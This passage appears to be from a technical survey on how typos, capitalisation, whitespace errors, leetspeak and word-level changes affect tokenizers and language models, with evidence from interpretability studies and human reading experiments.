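On inference, the source of the typos made little difference at 10% noise, but at 70% MulTypo was clearly the mildest. Across all five tasks and three noise levels, crude random edits came closer than MulTypo to the Wikipedia result in 11 of 15 comparisons, so the results support MulTypo as a realistic substitute for human errors less well than its developers conclude. Part of the reason may be that the Wikipedia collection also contains edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning, which do more damage than typos. MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged, which may help to explain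 why models score highly on mathematics when it supplies the typos.

Náplava and colleagues found that the amount of error matters more than the kind. In their tests on grammatical analysis, name recognition and translation, performance fell roughly in line with the share of edited tokens, and the decline was similar for quite different mixtures of errors. If that holds generally, a simple generator at a realistic noise level is a better test than a sophisticated one at an arbitrary level. There are exceptions, such as wrong capitals, which were especially harmful to name recognition.

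The most direct evidence about natural errors comes from a test on 2,223 Czech sentences that people had submitted to a translation website. A translation model trained on clean text scored 43.3 BLEU on the original sentences and 50.9 on hand-corrected versions. Training on KaziText's artificial errors raised the score on the original sentences to 47.0, closing about half the gap, and lowered the score on the corrected ones by only 0.4. This suggests that the artificial errors had a good deal in common with the real ones.

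In earlier translation research, Belinkov and Bisk found that training on one kind of noise helped little against others, and they concluded that human errors have features that the models of the time could not easily capture. Two years later, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reported better results from training on a mixture, with each token having a 60% chance of staying clean and a 10% chance of each of four artificial errors. Training on varied errors seems to matter more than imitating any one typist.

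This evidence supports using synthetic typos to compare models or find weaknesses. It gives less support to precise predictions, such as that a classifier will lose three points on real customer messages, because nearly all of it comes from tasks other than sentiment and paraphrase classification. For such predictions, a few hundred real messages with hand-checked labels would be more informative than a better typo generator.

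### What one wrong letter does to the input

Suppose a reviewer types "The ending is awgul", hitting "g" instead of the neighbouring "f". The input the model receives depends on how it divides text into units.

A model with a word-level vocabulary, common before subword tokenizers, has an entry for "awful" but none for "awgul". It replaces every word missing from its vocabulary with the same placeholder, so "awgul" and "lovwly" become identical. The model can then identify the writer's opinion only from the surrounding words.

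A subword tokenizer keeps all the letters of a misspelled word but splits it into pieces, so "awgul" might become "aw", "gu" and "l". Kumar and colleagues published real examples from BERT's tokenizer, which repeatedly takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the remaining letters. It split "natuee" (for "nature") into "nat", "ue" and "e", and "rathee" (for "rather") into "rat" and "hee". The researchers blame such fragments for BERT's errors on noisy text. Another typo in the same example sentence, "abd" (for "and"), stayed whole because it is in BERT's vocabulary, so a typo can do harm without adding any tokens.

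They also gave BERT whole words instead of fragments, which turned each misspelling into the placeholder. On sentence similarity with 5% of characters wrong, its correlation with human scores was 0.59, against 0.75 with the usual tokenizer. However, using whole words had already lowered the correlation from 0.89 to 0.69 on clean text, because BERT had not been pretrained that way, so the experiment is weak evidence about which tokenizer handles typos better.

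Some typos are common enough to have their own token in a tokenizer's vocabulary. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out that a tokenizer built from web text is more likely to keep "teh" whole than one built from edited text. The model can then learn what "teh" means the way it learns any other word. Random edits rarely produce such familiar errors, which is one reason they may be harder for a model than real typos at the same noise level.

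Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the disruption by counting the token edits that separate the clean and noisy versions. Replacing characters at random changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words at the same rate. This is partly because changing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words, whereas deleting 10% of words affects only 10%. The fragments that misspelled words break into add to the difference. Models with the same tokenizer also reacted more alike to character noise than models with different ones, which suggests that the tokenizer plays a part. But among cases with equal token changes, removing an important word still affected the model's representation more than misspelling one.

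A character-level model receives "a", "w", "g", "u", "l", so four of the five units are still correct. A byte-level model receives almost the same input, because computers store each unaccented English letter as one byte. No typo can break either sequence into unfamiliar pieces.

It was hard to tell whether this makes models more robust when the models being compared also differed in size and training data. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differ only in their tokenizers. The model with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer was substantially more robust than those with standard subword tokenizers, even though it was trained on less text. Its training was limited to a fixed number of tokens, and a byte usually covers less text than a subword. The model with TokenMonster, an unusual subword tokenizer that looks ahead before deciding where to split the text,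 was also substantially more robust than the standard ones. The test includes many changes besides typos, such as lookalike characters and missing accents, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage applies to typos alone.

*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) describes a compromise that keeps the input short. A small network reads the characters of each word and combines them into one unit for the main model. With up to 7 billion parameters, these models matched subword models on ordinary tasks and were significantly more robust to altered input.

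### How LLMs recover a misspelt word

Most LLMs still use subword tokens, yet they often answer correctly when a word is split into several tokens, and researchers have begun to trace how. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that each of the model's layers updates with information from other tokens. If the hidden state of a word's last fragment comes to resemble that of the intact word, the model has in effect reassembled the word.

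Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this with correctly spelt words that they split artificially. They copied hidden values from one run of a model into another and found two stages. First, attention in an early layer passes a weak signal about the earlier fragment to the last one. Then the next part of the layer combines that signal with the last fragment. In 12 models, this happened mostly within the first 6 to 30% of the layers. How well it works depends on where the word is split. Llama 2 treated "ad" and "vanced" almost like "advanced", but after "advance" and "d" it predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun a new word.

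The reassembled word also affects the answer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three LLMs multiple-choice questions split into single letters. The whole words reappeared in the hidden states, and removing them from the early layers onwards sharply reduced accuracy. Removing them only from later layers made little difference, presumably because the model had already used them. Single-letter input lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points and Llama-3.2-3B's by 31 to 36.

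Models have more trouble recovering a word from a typo than from an unusual split into tokens, because a typo also changes the letters. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in Llama 2 by checking which vocabulary word was closest to the hidden state of the last fragment. In the best layer, the closest word was the original more than 80% of the time for correctly spelt words split at random, but only about 40% of the time for words with one swapped, deleted or added letter. Counting a match in any layer raises these figures to 93% and 66%. Unfamiliar fragments therefore explain only part of the harm that typos do. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may recover more words.

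It is less clear how much the rest of the sentence helps a model repair a typo. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan", and inserted a random letter or digit into an important word of the definition. They looked for neurons, individual units in the network, that responded more to "youneg" than to either "young" or a correctly spelt but split "young". Many of these neurons were in the middle layers, which combine information from the whole sentence, so Tsuji and colleagues concluded that context is central to repairing typos. *Word Form Matters* (2025) found nearly the opposite for words with scrambled letters. Models relied mainly on the word's form, and damaging the context made little difference. The two results may be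 compatible, since a scrambled word still contains all its letters, but neither shows what happens with an ordinary typo.

Researchers have not found a separate spelling corrector inside the models either. When Tsuji and colleagues switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most to typos in the smallest Gemma 2 model, accuracy fell from 86% to 73% on misspelt definitions and from 100% to 84% on clean ones. Switching off random neurons barely changed accuracy on either. The typo-responsive neurons evidently matter for processing text in general, and the method cannot distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that are disrupted by them.

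Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, traced how errors spread through five LLMs with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model on a corrupted question and replaced some of its hidden states with those from a run on the clean question. In the early layers, the replacement affected the answer most at the corrupted words. In later layers, it had more effect at the uncorrupted words, and finally at the position where the model produces its answer. If the model doesn't repair a word in the early layers, the error spreads to the rest of the text.

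A simple classifier that used only the output of the model's first layer could partly predict failure. It rated a failing input as riskier than a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Flagging the riskiest 10% of inputs caught 2.6 times as many failures as flagging 10% at random, so a system could ask the user to rephrase before it answers. These figures also cover deleted words, replaced words and irrelevant sentences. The only spelling errors tested were words with shuffled inner letters, so the method may work better or worse on everyday typos.

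## Case changes, whitespace errors and leetspeak: rules and effects on the input

Changing a word's case, adding a stray space or replacing a letter with a digit usually leaves the word recognizable to a reader but changes the characters the computer receives. Some tokenizers undo some of these changes before the text reaches the model, so the same test can be hard for one model and have no effect on another.

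### Changes of case

Researchers mostly use four rules, which do the following to "A warm, funny film":

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| All lower case | a warm, funny film |
| All upper case | A WARM, FUNNY FILM |
| First letter of each word | A Warm, Funny Film |
| Random letters | A wArm, fuNny fiLm |

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software library of 68 text changes, including the last three rules. Random changes need a noise level, just as typos do. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) tests compressed LLMs by switching the case of letters in either direction, so "of" can become "oF" and "France" can become "france". Sometimes a rule has nothing to change. The GLUE version of SST-2, for instance, is already in lower case.

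Readers recognize a letter in either case. *Visual similarity effects on masked priming* describes "A" and "a" as equally good evidence for any word that contains the letter. A computer stores them as different characters, and the way the text is prepared determines whether that difference reaches the model.

Whether a case change alters BERT's input depends on the version, since Google released both a cased and an uncased one. The uncased version converts all text to lower case before tokenizing it, according to Microsoft's *bert base uncased*, so "good", "Good" and "GOOD" reach the model as the same token. Changing the case therefore cannot change the prediction, regardless of what the model has learned about capitals.

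The cased version keeps capitals and, according to Hugging Face's *BERT base model (cased)*, distinguishes "english" from "English". Frequent words such as "good" and "Good" can each have their own token, but the model has to learn from its training text that they mean the same. "GOOD" is rarer, so the tokenizer may split it into pieces such as "GO" and "OD". Random capitals are worse because each letter can take two forms, so a word of *n* letters has 2ⁿ versions. "Good" has 16 and "disappointing" has 8,192, nearly all of them too rare to have their own token.

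Paik and von der Wense (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Uncased Tokenization for Clinical Notes*, measured the effect by converting whole evaluation sets to lower or upper case. On one of these sets, the large inference dataset MNLI, the cased and uncased versions of BERT both scored about 83% with clean text. Converting the text to lower case lowered the cased version's score by about half a point, while converting it to upper case lowered the score by 36 to 38 points. The difference makes sense because ordinary English is mostly in lower case, so removing capitals changes only a few words, while capitalizing everything changes nearly all of them.

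Lowercasing did more harm where capitals carry information. It lowered the cased version's scores by 19 and 14 points on two tasks that involve finding names and other identifying details in patient records. Names matter less in sentiment and paraphrase classification.

Models can handle irregular capitals better after training on text that contains them. Paik and von der Wense trained cased BERT further on hospital notes, which often have irregular capitals, and the loss from all capitals on a medical version of the inference task fell from 38 points to 22. They also tried a compromise that keeps the uncased tokens but marks each one to show whether the word was lowercase, uppercase, capitalized or mixed, so the model can use the capitals or ignore them. With this marker and the same further training, capitals lowered scores by less than one point on every task except one, where the drop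 was 2.5 points.

Most LLMs distinguish capitals from lower-case letters, because they have to write text that people want to read. Changing the case of a question can therefore change the answer, sometimes for the better. Ackerman and colleagues asked Llama 2, an older model, whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. It wrongly answered "yes" when the question was in lower case and correctly answered "no" when it was in capitals.

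Before running a case test, a researcher should check whether the model is cased or uncased. A paper that reports only that "BERT" withstood case changes is hard to interpret, since the uncased version would pass even if it had learned nothing. Reporting lower-case and upper-case results separately also helps, because an average would hide a difference as large as the one on MNLI.

### Extra, missing and misplaced spaces

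The table shows the main whitespace errors, with "␣" standing for a space.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | funny␣film |
| Doubled space | funny␣␣film |
| Tab or newline instead of a space | funny[tab]film |
| Missing space | funnyfilm |
| Space inside a word | fun␣ny␣film |

A generator usually applies these changes to randomly chosen gaps or words. Joining words needs a limit, because several missing spaces in a row produce one very long word. *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) joins the first two words with probability *p*, adds a third with probability *p*², and so on. At *p* = 0.8, the first three probabilities are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51. If a test combines several kinds of noise, their order matters. In Tran's library, capitalizing the words of "hello world" and then joining them gives "HelloWorld", whereas joining them first gives "Helloworld".

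A doubled space may never reach the model. Altıntaş and colleagues document how 14 tokenizers treat runs of spaces, tabs and newlines. Their approaches fall into a few groups:

| Treatment of extra whitespace | Examples | Effect of a doubled space |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce every run to one space | Multilingual BERT, XGLM | None |
| Give every whitespace character its own token | GPT-2 | An extra token |
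| Keep runs, with tokens for common lengths | Llama 3.2, GPT-4o, Qwen 3, Gemma 2 | Usually an extra or a different token |
| Keep every byte | ByT5 | One extra byte |

English BERT splits text at whitespace like the multilingual version, so it also ignores doubled spaces. RoBERTa uses GPT-2's kind of tokenizer, which keeps the extra spaces. A test with doubled spaces would therefore make BERT look more robust than RoBERTa, but only because their tokenizers handle spaces differently.

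Tokenizers for recent LLMs keep extra whitespace because it can carry meaning. In Python, for example, the number of spaces at the start of a line determines which lines belong together. A tokenizer that reduced those spaces to one would remove this information from the model's input.

Even when the extra space reaches the model, the words around it usually keep the same tokens. For example, "funny" is still "funny", with a meaningless token beside it. This is usually harmless, but Tran gives examples of multiple-choice science questions where doubling the spaces turned a correct answer into a wrong one. He chose these examples to show that this can happen, so they don't show how often it does. He also lists spaces or newlines before and after the whole text among the most disruptive changes, but gives no figures.

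Replacing a space with a tab can also change how the next word is tokenized. Many tokenizers store the space as part of the word that follows it, so "hello" and " hello" are different tokens. If a tab replaces the space, the tokenizer can't use the word's usual token, which includes the space. TokenMonster treats the two forms of "hello" as one, and Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency is one reason it was robust in their tests.

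A missing space does more damage than a doubled one because it changes the words. Most tokenizers first cut the text at spaces and punctuation, then look for known pieces within each part. They treat "funnyfilm" as a single unknown word and may not split it between "funny" and "film". A misplaced space affects two words. In Turkish, "gün sayısı" means "number of days". When the space moved one letter to the right, Llama 3.2's tokenizer produced "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", so neither word remained intact.

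A space inserted into a word splits it, and the parts can themselves be words. In "The ending was hope less", a model has to combine "hope" and "less" to recover the criticism. LLMs can often reassemble a word that a tokenizer has cut into unusual pieces, but here the text also contains a space, which normally marks the start of a new word.

Eger and Benz's experiments with RoBERTa support part of this argument. They call their changes attacks but drew them at random, so the noise is non-adversarial. When RoBERTa had to flag abusive comments, joining words lowered its performance by at most about 10 points, while inserting symbols into words lowered it by 30 at the highest noise level. Inserted symbols were also among the most harmful changes on sentence inference. However, a space was only one of many symbols they inserted, and they note that the noise levels of their methods are not directly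 comparable.

Before running the model on a whitespace test, a researcher can compare the tokens of the clean and noisy versions. If the tokens are the same, the prediction cannot change, and the case should be counted separately from those where the noise changed the tokens. If a space is missing or misplaced, the researcher can also check that the meaning is unchanged, since "nowhere" and "now here" differ by one space.

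### Repairing word boundaries

Spell checkers are poorly suited to spacing errors. *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* explains that nearly all correction methods use spaces to find the words they should check. If the spaces may be wrong, the program has to consider many more possibilities. It needs the surrounding words to choose between them, especially when the error has produced real words, as in "for got".

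Bast, Hertel and Mohamed (2020), in *Tokenization Repair in the Presence of Spelling Errors*, treat spacing as a separate problem. Their program corrects the spaces and leaves the spelling alone. For example, it should turn "Tispa per isabout" into "Tis paper is about", with the error in "Tis" still there. It works through the text one letter at a time:

1. It takes the next letter and creates two candidates, one with a space before the letter and one without.
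2. A language model that works on characters estimates how probable each candidate is, given the text so far. In the best version, another model also takes the letters that follow into account.
3. The program adds a penalty if the candidate differs from the spacing in the original text.
4. It keeps the five best candidates and moves on to the next letter.

In the basic version, the final text is the one with the lowest score:

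score = −log(probability of the text) + *a* × (spaces added) + *b* × (spaces removed)

The penalties *a* and *b* determine how readily the program changes spaces. With high penalties, it changes a space only if the language model scores the new version much higher. With both at zero, it ignores the original spacing, which is appropriate only when all spaces are missing. Many earlier methods deleted every space and started again, although most spaces in an ordinary text are correct. Bast and colleagues chose the penalties that produced the largest number of fully correct passages, because a program that repairs mostly clean text must avoid adding errors.

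They also found it crucial to train the language model on text with spelling errors. A model trained only on clean text assigns low probability to both "algoritm" and "algo ritm", so its probabilities provide little basis for choosing between them.

Spelling is easier to correct when the spacing is right, because the letters of each word are already grouped together. One passage from a scanned article read "Mqr ymay have k i ssecl John". The best spell checker in the comparison changed it to "Mqr may have k i secl John". Once the spaces were repaired, the same spell checker produced "Mary may have kissed John". A system that corrects both spacing and spelling should therefore repair the spacing first.

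Repair does much more than ordinary whitespace clean-up, which only reduces each run of spaces, tabs and newlines to one space. Clean-up needs no language model and cannot damage a review or a question, but it does not fix a missing space, as in "funnyfilm", or a space inside a word, as in "fun ny".

### Leetspeak substitution

A leetspeak generator replaces letters using a table of substitutes. The digits below are common choices, and the symbols are some of those used in Ayadi and colleagues' version.

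| Letter | Digit | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | @ |
| e | 3 | € |
| i | 1 | ! |
| o | 0 | ° |
| s | 5 | § |
| t | 7 | – |

The program can replace some of the letters in the table or all of them. With the digits, the example sentence becomes:

- **No substitution:** A warm, funny film that I would happily watch again
- **Partial:** A w4rm, funny film that I would h4ppily watch ag4in
- **Full:** 4 w4rm, funny f1lm 7h47 1 w0uld h4pp1ly w47ch 4g41n

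Full substitution changes 15 of the 41 letters and 9 of the 10 words, all except "funny", which contains none of the six letters. "Excellent" would become "3xc3ll3n7", so the same rule can leave one opinion word intact and heavily alter another. To keep the noise level even, a researcher has to count the changed letters rather than rely on the setting.

Ayadi and colleagues use 93 substitutions, more than the 52 upper- and lowercase letters, so some letters must have more than one substitute. The substitute can depend on case, with "B" becoming "8" and "b" becoming "6". Some substitutes are symbols such as "§" and "°", which few people would type in place of a letter, so this version is less typical of real leetspeak than one with only digits.

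Each kind of noise has two levels, 4 and 16, which set the number of changes per prompt. The sample question, "What is the capital of France?", has 24 letters. Sixteen substitutions would alter two thirds of them, but would hardly be noticeable in a long passage.

Digits disrupt tokenization more than most typos do. GPT-2's tokenizer and many later ones separate letters from digits before they look for known pieces, so "h4pp1ly" becomes at least five tokens: "h", "4", "pp", "1" and "ly". A typo such as "hapily" might break into only two or three larger pieces. The separation also prevents a familiar leetspeak word such as "n00b" from having its own token, however often it appears in the training text, so the model has to learn it as a sequence of tokens.

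Other tokenizers allow letters and digits in the same token, including those of BLOOM, XGLM, TokenMonster and multilingual BERT, according to Altıntaş and colleagues. BERT's tokenizer splits at punctuation, however, so "w@rm" breaks into at least three pieces, while "w4rm" may break into fewer. In a byte-level model, replacing a letter with a digit changes only one byte, while a symbol such as "€" takes three bytes and disrupts the sequence somewhat more.

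Lower-casing doesn't undo leetspeak that writes "3" for "e", because "3" has no lower-case form. Some tokenizers also replace unusual versions of a character with the ordinary one, such as the wide "Ａ" from Japanese keyboards with "A". XGLM's tokenizer does this, and XGLM lost only 11% of its accuracy on text with decorative characters, compared with an average of 53% across the 14 models. But this replacement can't undo leetspeak written with digits, because "3" is already an ordinary character. Only a program that can convert "3" to "e" could restore the word, and it would have to leave genuine numbers unchanged.

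### How well people read words with digits in them

Leetspeak is label-preserving only if readers can still understand the text. The best-known evidence comes from *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5* (Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras, 2008), which tested Spanish students who had no knowledge of leetspeak. A string of characters appeared on a screen for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for most people to notice. A real or invented word then replaced it, and the students pressed a button to indicate which it was. Readers respond faster if the first string helps them recognize the word.

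The table shows the average response times to real words in the second experiment, which had 24 participants.

| Hidden string before "MATERIAL" | Example | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| The same word | MATERIAL | 558 ms |
| Digits that resemble the letters | M4T3R14L | 563 ms |
| Digits that don't resemble the letters | M6T2R76L | 599 ms |
| Other letters | MOTURUOL | 607 ms |

Leetspeak helped almost as much as the word itself, and the 5-millisecond difference was not statistically significant. Symbols that looked like the letters worked equally well, so the effect comes from the shape of the characters rather than from their being digits. In *Priming by NUMB3R5 Does Not Involve Top-Down Feedback*, Kinoshita and Lagoutaris found the same benefit for single letters as for three-letter words. Readers apparently don't need to recognize the word before they can read "4" as "A".

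These experiments measure a very early stage of reading, and the students never had to read a whole text in leetspeak. *Age-Related Differences in Processing Unconventional Text Formats* comes closer to ordinary reading. In that study, 303 adults aged 18 to 84 read five-word sentences in lower case, upper case, mixed case and leetspeak. Mixed case slowed them moderately. Leetspeak slowed them the most, especially the older readers, and slightly reduced their comprehension.

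Besides the number of digits, legibility depends on whether each substitute resembles its letter, as the comparison between M4T3R14L and M6T2R76L shows, and on whether enough real letters remain to show that the string is a word. Perea and colleagues suggest that the effect may be much weaker if a string consists only of digits or has several in a row, although they didn't test this. Full substitution easily produces such strings. With the table above, "Is it safe to eat?" becomes "15 17 54f3 70 347?", in which four of the five words are plain numbers. A reader may be able to work it out, but a classifier's failure on it is little evidence that the classifier fails on ordinary noise.

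Limiting the number of changed letters doesn't solve the problem. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) replaced letters with similar-looking characters from more than 100 writing systems. They showed crowd workers two altered versions of the same word, without the original, and asked which was more legible, or whether both or neither were legible. A statistical model that used only the share of letters replaced and their similarity to the substitutes agreed with the researchers' own judgements of legibility just 57% of the time. The model didn't use information about which letters had changed or where they were in the word.

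All three workers gave the same answer for 49% of the pairs, and at least two agreed on 93%. The words appeared on their own and most of the substitutes were stranger than digits, so these figures don't apply directly to leetspeak in a sentence. But they are another reason to check a sample of the altered texts with several readers. Words that would turn entirely into digits are also best left unchanged.

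### Character noise at a glance

The table covers typos as well as the noise described above. "Yes" means that the step makes the clean and noisy versions identical, so the noise cannot affect a model that receives the resulting text.

| Type | Example | Usual cause | Does lower-casing remove it? | Does whitespace clean-up remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra letter | firsdt | Hitting two keys at once | No | No |
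| Missing letter | tomorow | Spelling by sound, missed key | No | No |
| Wrong letter | awgul | Hitting a neighbouring key | No | No |
| Swapped letters | fnuny | Poor timing between fingers | No | No |
| Repeated letter | sooo | Emphasis, key pressed too long | No | No |
| Common misspelling | recieve | Not knowing the spelling | No | No |
| Missing capitals | john | Saving effort | Yes | No |
| All capitals | GOOD | Emphasis, Caps Lock | Yes | No |
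| Stray capitals | SUre | Holding Shift too long | Yes | No |
| Doubled space | funny␣␣film | Pressing the space bar twice, copying | No | Yes |
| Tab or newline between words | funny[tab]film | Copying from a PDF or table | No | Yes |
| Missing space | ofthe | Missing the space bar | No | No |
| Space inside a word | sp ent | Scanning, mistimed space bar | No | No |
| Leetspeak | h4ppy | Wordplay, avoiding filters | No | No |

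## Word-level noise, and how to check that the label survives

People also type a word twice, leave one out, or rewrite half a sentence and forget to adjust the rest. Researchers imitate these mistakes with simple rules, but changing a word is more likely than changing a letter to alter the correct label.

### Rules that change words

The examples in the table come from Moradi and Samwald and from Ayadi and colleagues.

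| Rule | Example | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a word | another name → another name name | Noise |
| Drop a word | How much was a ticket → How much a ticket | Noise |
| Change the word order | the most common eye color → the common most color eye | Noise |
| Break the agreement | What does a barometer measure? → What do a barometer measure? | Noise |
| Change the tense | are zero points called love → were zero points called love | Noise or rewording |
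| Insert slang | the capital of France? → the capital of France rofl? | Informal style |
| Insert an emoji | the capital of France? → the capital of France? 🙂 | Informal style |
| Use synonyms | precious stone → valued rock | Rewording |
| Add a fitting word | the capital of France → the capital city of France | Rewording |
| Translate a word | France → 法国 | Rewording |
| Add or remove a negation | is known as → is not known as | Change of meaning |

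A change is noise if the writer would correct it on noticing it. A repeated word, as in "name name", is noise, but "valued rock" is just another choice of words. A change of tense can be either. "Yesterday I watch the film" is a mistake, while "were zero points called love" is a correct question about the past. Slang and emojis resemble leetspeak because writers add them on purpose.

The distinction affects how to interpret a wrong answer. A model that fails after a synonym replacement may have failed because it doesn't know the synonym, not because it handles untidy text badly. Negation, by contrast, often changes the correct answer, and Moradi and Samwald included it to see whether models change their answers when they should.

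Some word errors are more realistic than others, because people overlook them. Staub, Dodge and Cohen, in *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, showed 51 students sentences such as "Amanda jumped off the the swing" and asked whether anything was wrong. The students noticed a repeated "the" 46% of the time, a missing "the" 68% of the time, and a repeated noun, as in "swing swing", 90% of the time.

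People overlook swapped words less often. *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions* (Huang and Staub, 2021) describes French experiments in which readers accepted 12 to 16% of sentences like "The white was cat big" as grammatical. They accepted about 3% of sentences that a swap could not repair, such as "The white was cat slowly".

If writers overlook the same errors in their own text, a realistic generator should mostly repeat and drop short words such as "the". Ayadi and colleagues drop only filler words such as "and", "to" and "actually", which is also less likely to change the label. Moradi and Samwald's rule can drop any word, including the only word in a review that expresses an opinion.

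### How the correct label can change

A typo can produce another real word. One extra letter turns "The film is a treat" into "The film is a threat", and a swap turns "trail" into "trial", an example from *Exploring the Character Transposition Effect and Locus in Chinese Word Recognition*. Several such typos can occur together, as in "A wan his driving as car", an example from *BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021) in which all three misspelt words are real words. A reader who sees "threat" has no sign that it is a typo, as they would with a nonword such as "awgul".

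If a program deletes a random word from "The film is not good", it has a one in five chance of removing "not" and turning criticism into praise. Deleting "never", "hardly" or "without" can have the same effect. Eger and Benz mention researchers who attacked filters for abusive comments by inserting "not". Because this inverts the meaning of the sentence, a filter that changes its answer may well be right.

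Replacing a word with a synonym can fail because most words have several senses, and the synonym may fit the wrong one. Moradi and Samwald took synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and their program turned a question about the diameter of a golf ball into one about "the diam of a golf game ball". In a film review, replacing "cool" with "chilly" could turn praise for the film into a complaint about the temperature in the cinema.

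Capitals sometimes distinguish two words, as with "Polish" and "polish" or "Turkey" and "turkey". In "Do the new visa rules affect US students?", "US" means the country, but "us students" could mean the writer and some classmates. Keller and colleagues' data contains a lower-case headline that begins "china gives us regulators access", where only the context shows that "us" is a country. Lower-casing rarely affects sentiment, but it can make two questions differ in meaning.

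Paraphrase classification is especially sensitive to a change in only one of the two texts. Ribeiro and colleagues use such changes in directional tests, where the correct answer should change in a known way. If two duplicate questions ask about the population of England and the program changes one to ask about Turkey, they are no longer duplicates. Making the same name change in both questions usually preserves the label.

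Their other examples show how small the difference can be:

- **An added word:** "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?"
- **A different time:** "Is Jordan Perry an advisor?" and "Did Jordan Perry use to be an advisor?"
- **A different order:** "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?"

None of these pairs is a duplicate. Moradi and Samwald treat a change of tense as safe, but the second pair suggests that it isn't always safe for paraphrases. A typo can also make the label wrong, for example by turning "Iran" into "Iraq" in one question. Duplicate pairs are at greater risk because a random change can easily make two questions differ in meaning but will rarely make two different questions mean the same.

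Capitals can strengthen an opinion, as the extra letters in "sooo good" do, which may change the label on a five-point scale. Random emojis are riskier. An angry face after "The ending surprised me" turns a neutral remark into a complaint, and "lol" after "Great acting" can turn praise into mockery.

### Testing the claim on readers

In Moradi and Samwald's study, the 94% rating for understandable texts with the same meaning applies only to the rules that should be safe: all the character-level rules, repeated words, agreement errors and changes of tense. The 20 participants each compared 30 of these texts with the originals, and each text had one to three changes.

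The remaining 6% is enough to matter when a model is accurate, but the share of wrong labels is probably lower, since a text's meaning can change while its sentiment stays the same. However, seeing the original makes a garbled text easier to understand, so the study may have overestimated how readable the texts were on their own.

Each participant then judged 20 texts altered by dropping words, using synonyms, adding or removing negations, or changing the word order. The results were much worse:

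| Judgement | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Meaningful and consistent with the original label | 39% |
| Meaningful, but needs a new label | 12% |
| No longer meaningful | 49% |

Because of this risk, three annotators checked by hand the texts with dropped words, synonyms and negations. If a change had made the original label wrong, they corrected the label. If no label fitted or the text no longer made sense, they discarded the text. They continued until they had 200 usable texts per dataset for each rule and each noise level.

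The number of texts they had to check shows how quickly the damage grows. The table gives the share of texts they could keep, including those with corrected labels, for movie reviews and STS-B sentence pairs.

| Rule | Reviews, 1 change | Reviews, up to 4 changes | Sentence pairs, 1 change | Sentence pairs, up to 4 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped words | 84% | 44% | 83% | 49% |
| Synonyms | 90% | 69% | 87% | 66% |
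| Negation | 69% | 62% | 79% | 69% |

The annotators accepted far more texts with a single change than the participants did. The two groups judged different texts, and the participants' set also included changes of word order, which may explain part of the gap. The participants may also have been stricter. Either way, "meaningful" is evidently a matter of judgement, and a researcher should define it before checking starts.

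Moradi and Samwald grouped word-order changes with the risky rules but didn't filter the reordered texts. Models may therefore have lost some accuracy because some of those texts no longer made sense.

Hand filtering is also slow. Each check took about a minute, so checking the texts with one change took roughly 60 hours across the five datasets. This helps explain why many researchers rely on rules they expect to preserve the label.

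### How well people read jumbled words

Researchers often justify character noise by pointing out that people can read scrambled text. The popular version of this idea comes from a message that spread online in September 2003, according to which research at Cambridge University had found that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last letters stay in place. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a research institute in Cambridge, knew of no such research there. The idea goes back to Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham.

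The message was easy to read partly because it was predictable and many of its words were intact. Words of two or three letters can't change under this rule, and in one sentence of the message 8 of the 15 words were unchanged. Many of the scrambled words had only neighbouring letters swapped, and none had turned into another word. The same rule can produce much harder text, such as "aimttded the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet" (admitted the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient). Some scrambled sentences have more than one solution. "The sprehas had ponits and patles" could be about sherpas with pitons and plates or shapers with points and pleats.

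In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) measured how much swapped letters hinder reading by tracking the eye movements of 30 students as they read 80 sentences. In the altered sentences, about 40% of the words had two neighbouring letters swapped.

| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – |
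| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered comprehension questions accurately, though half said they hadn't understood a few words. In *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in younger and older adults. Swapped letters slowed both groups, but average comprehension was 94% and didn't differ significantly between altered and normal sentences. Participants knew some letters might be mixed up, and the researchers had excluded swaps that produced real words.

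Scrambled text is harder to read, but light scrambling mostly slows readers down rather than impairing their understanding. They can still recognize a positive review, so slower reading doesn't invalidate the label.

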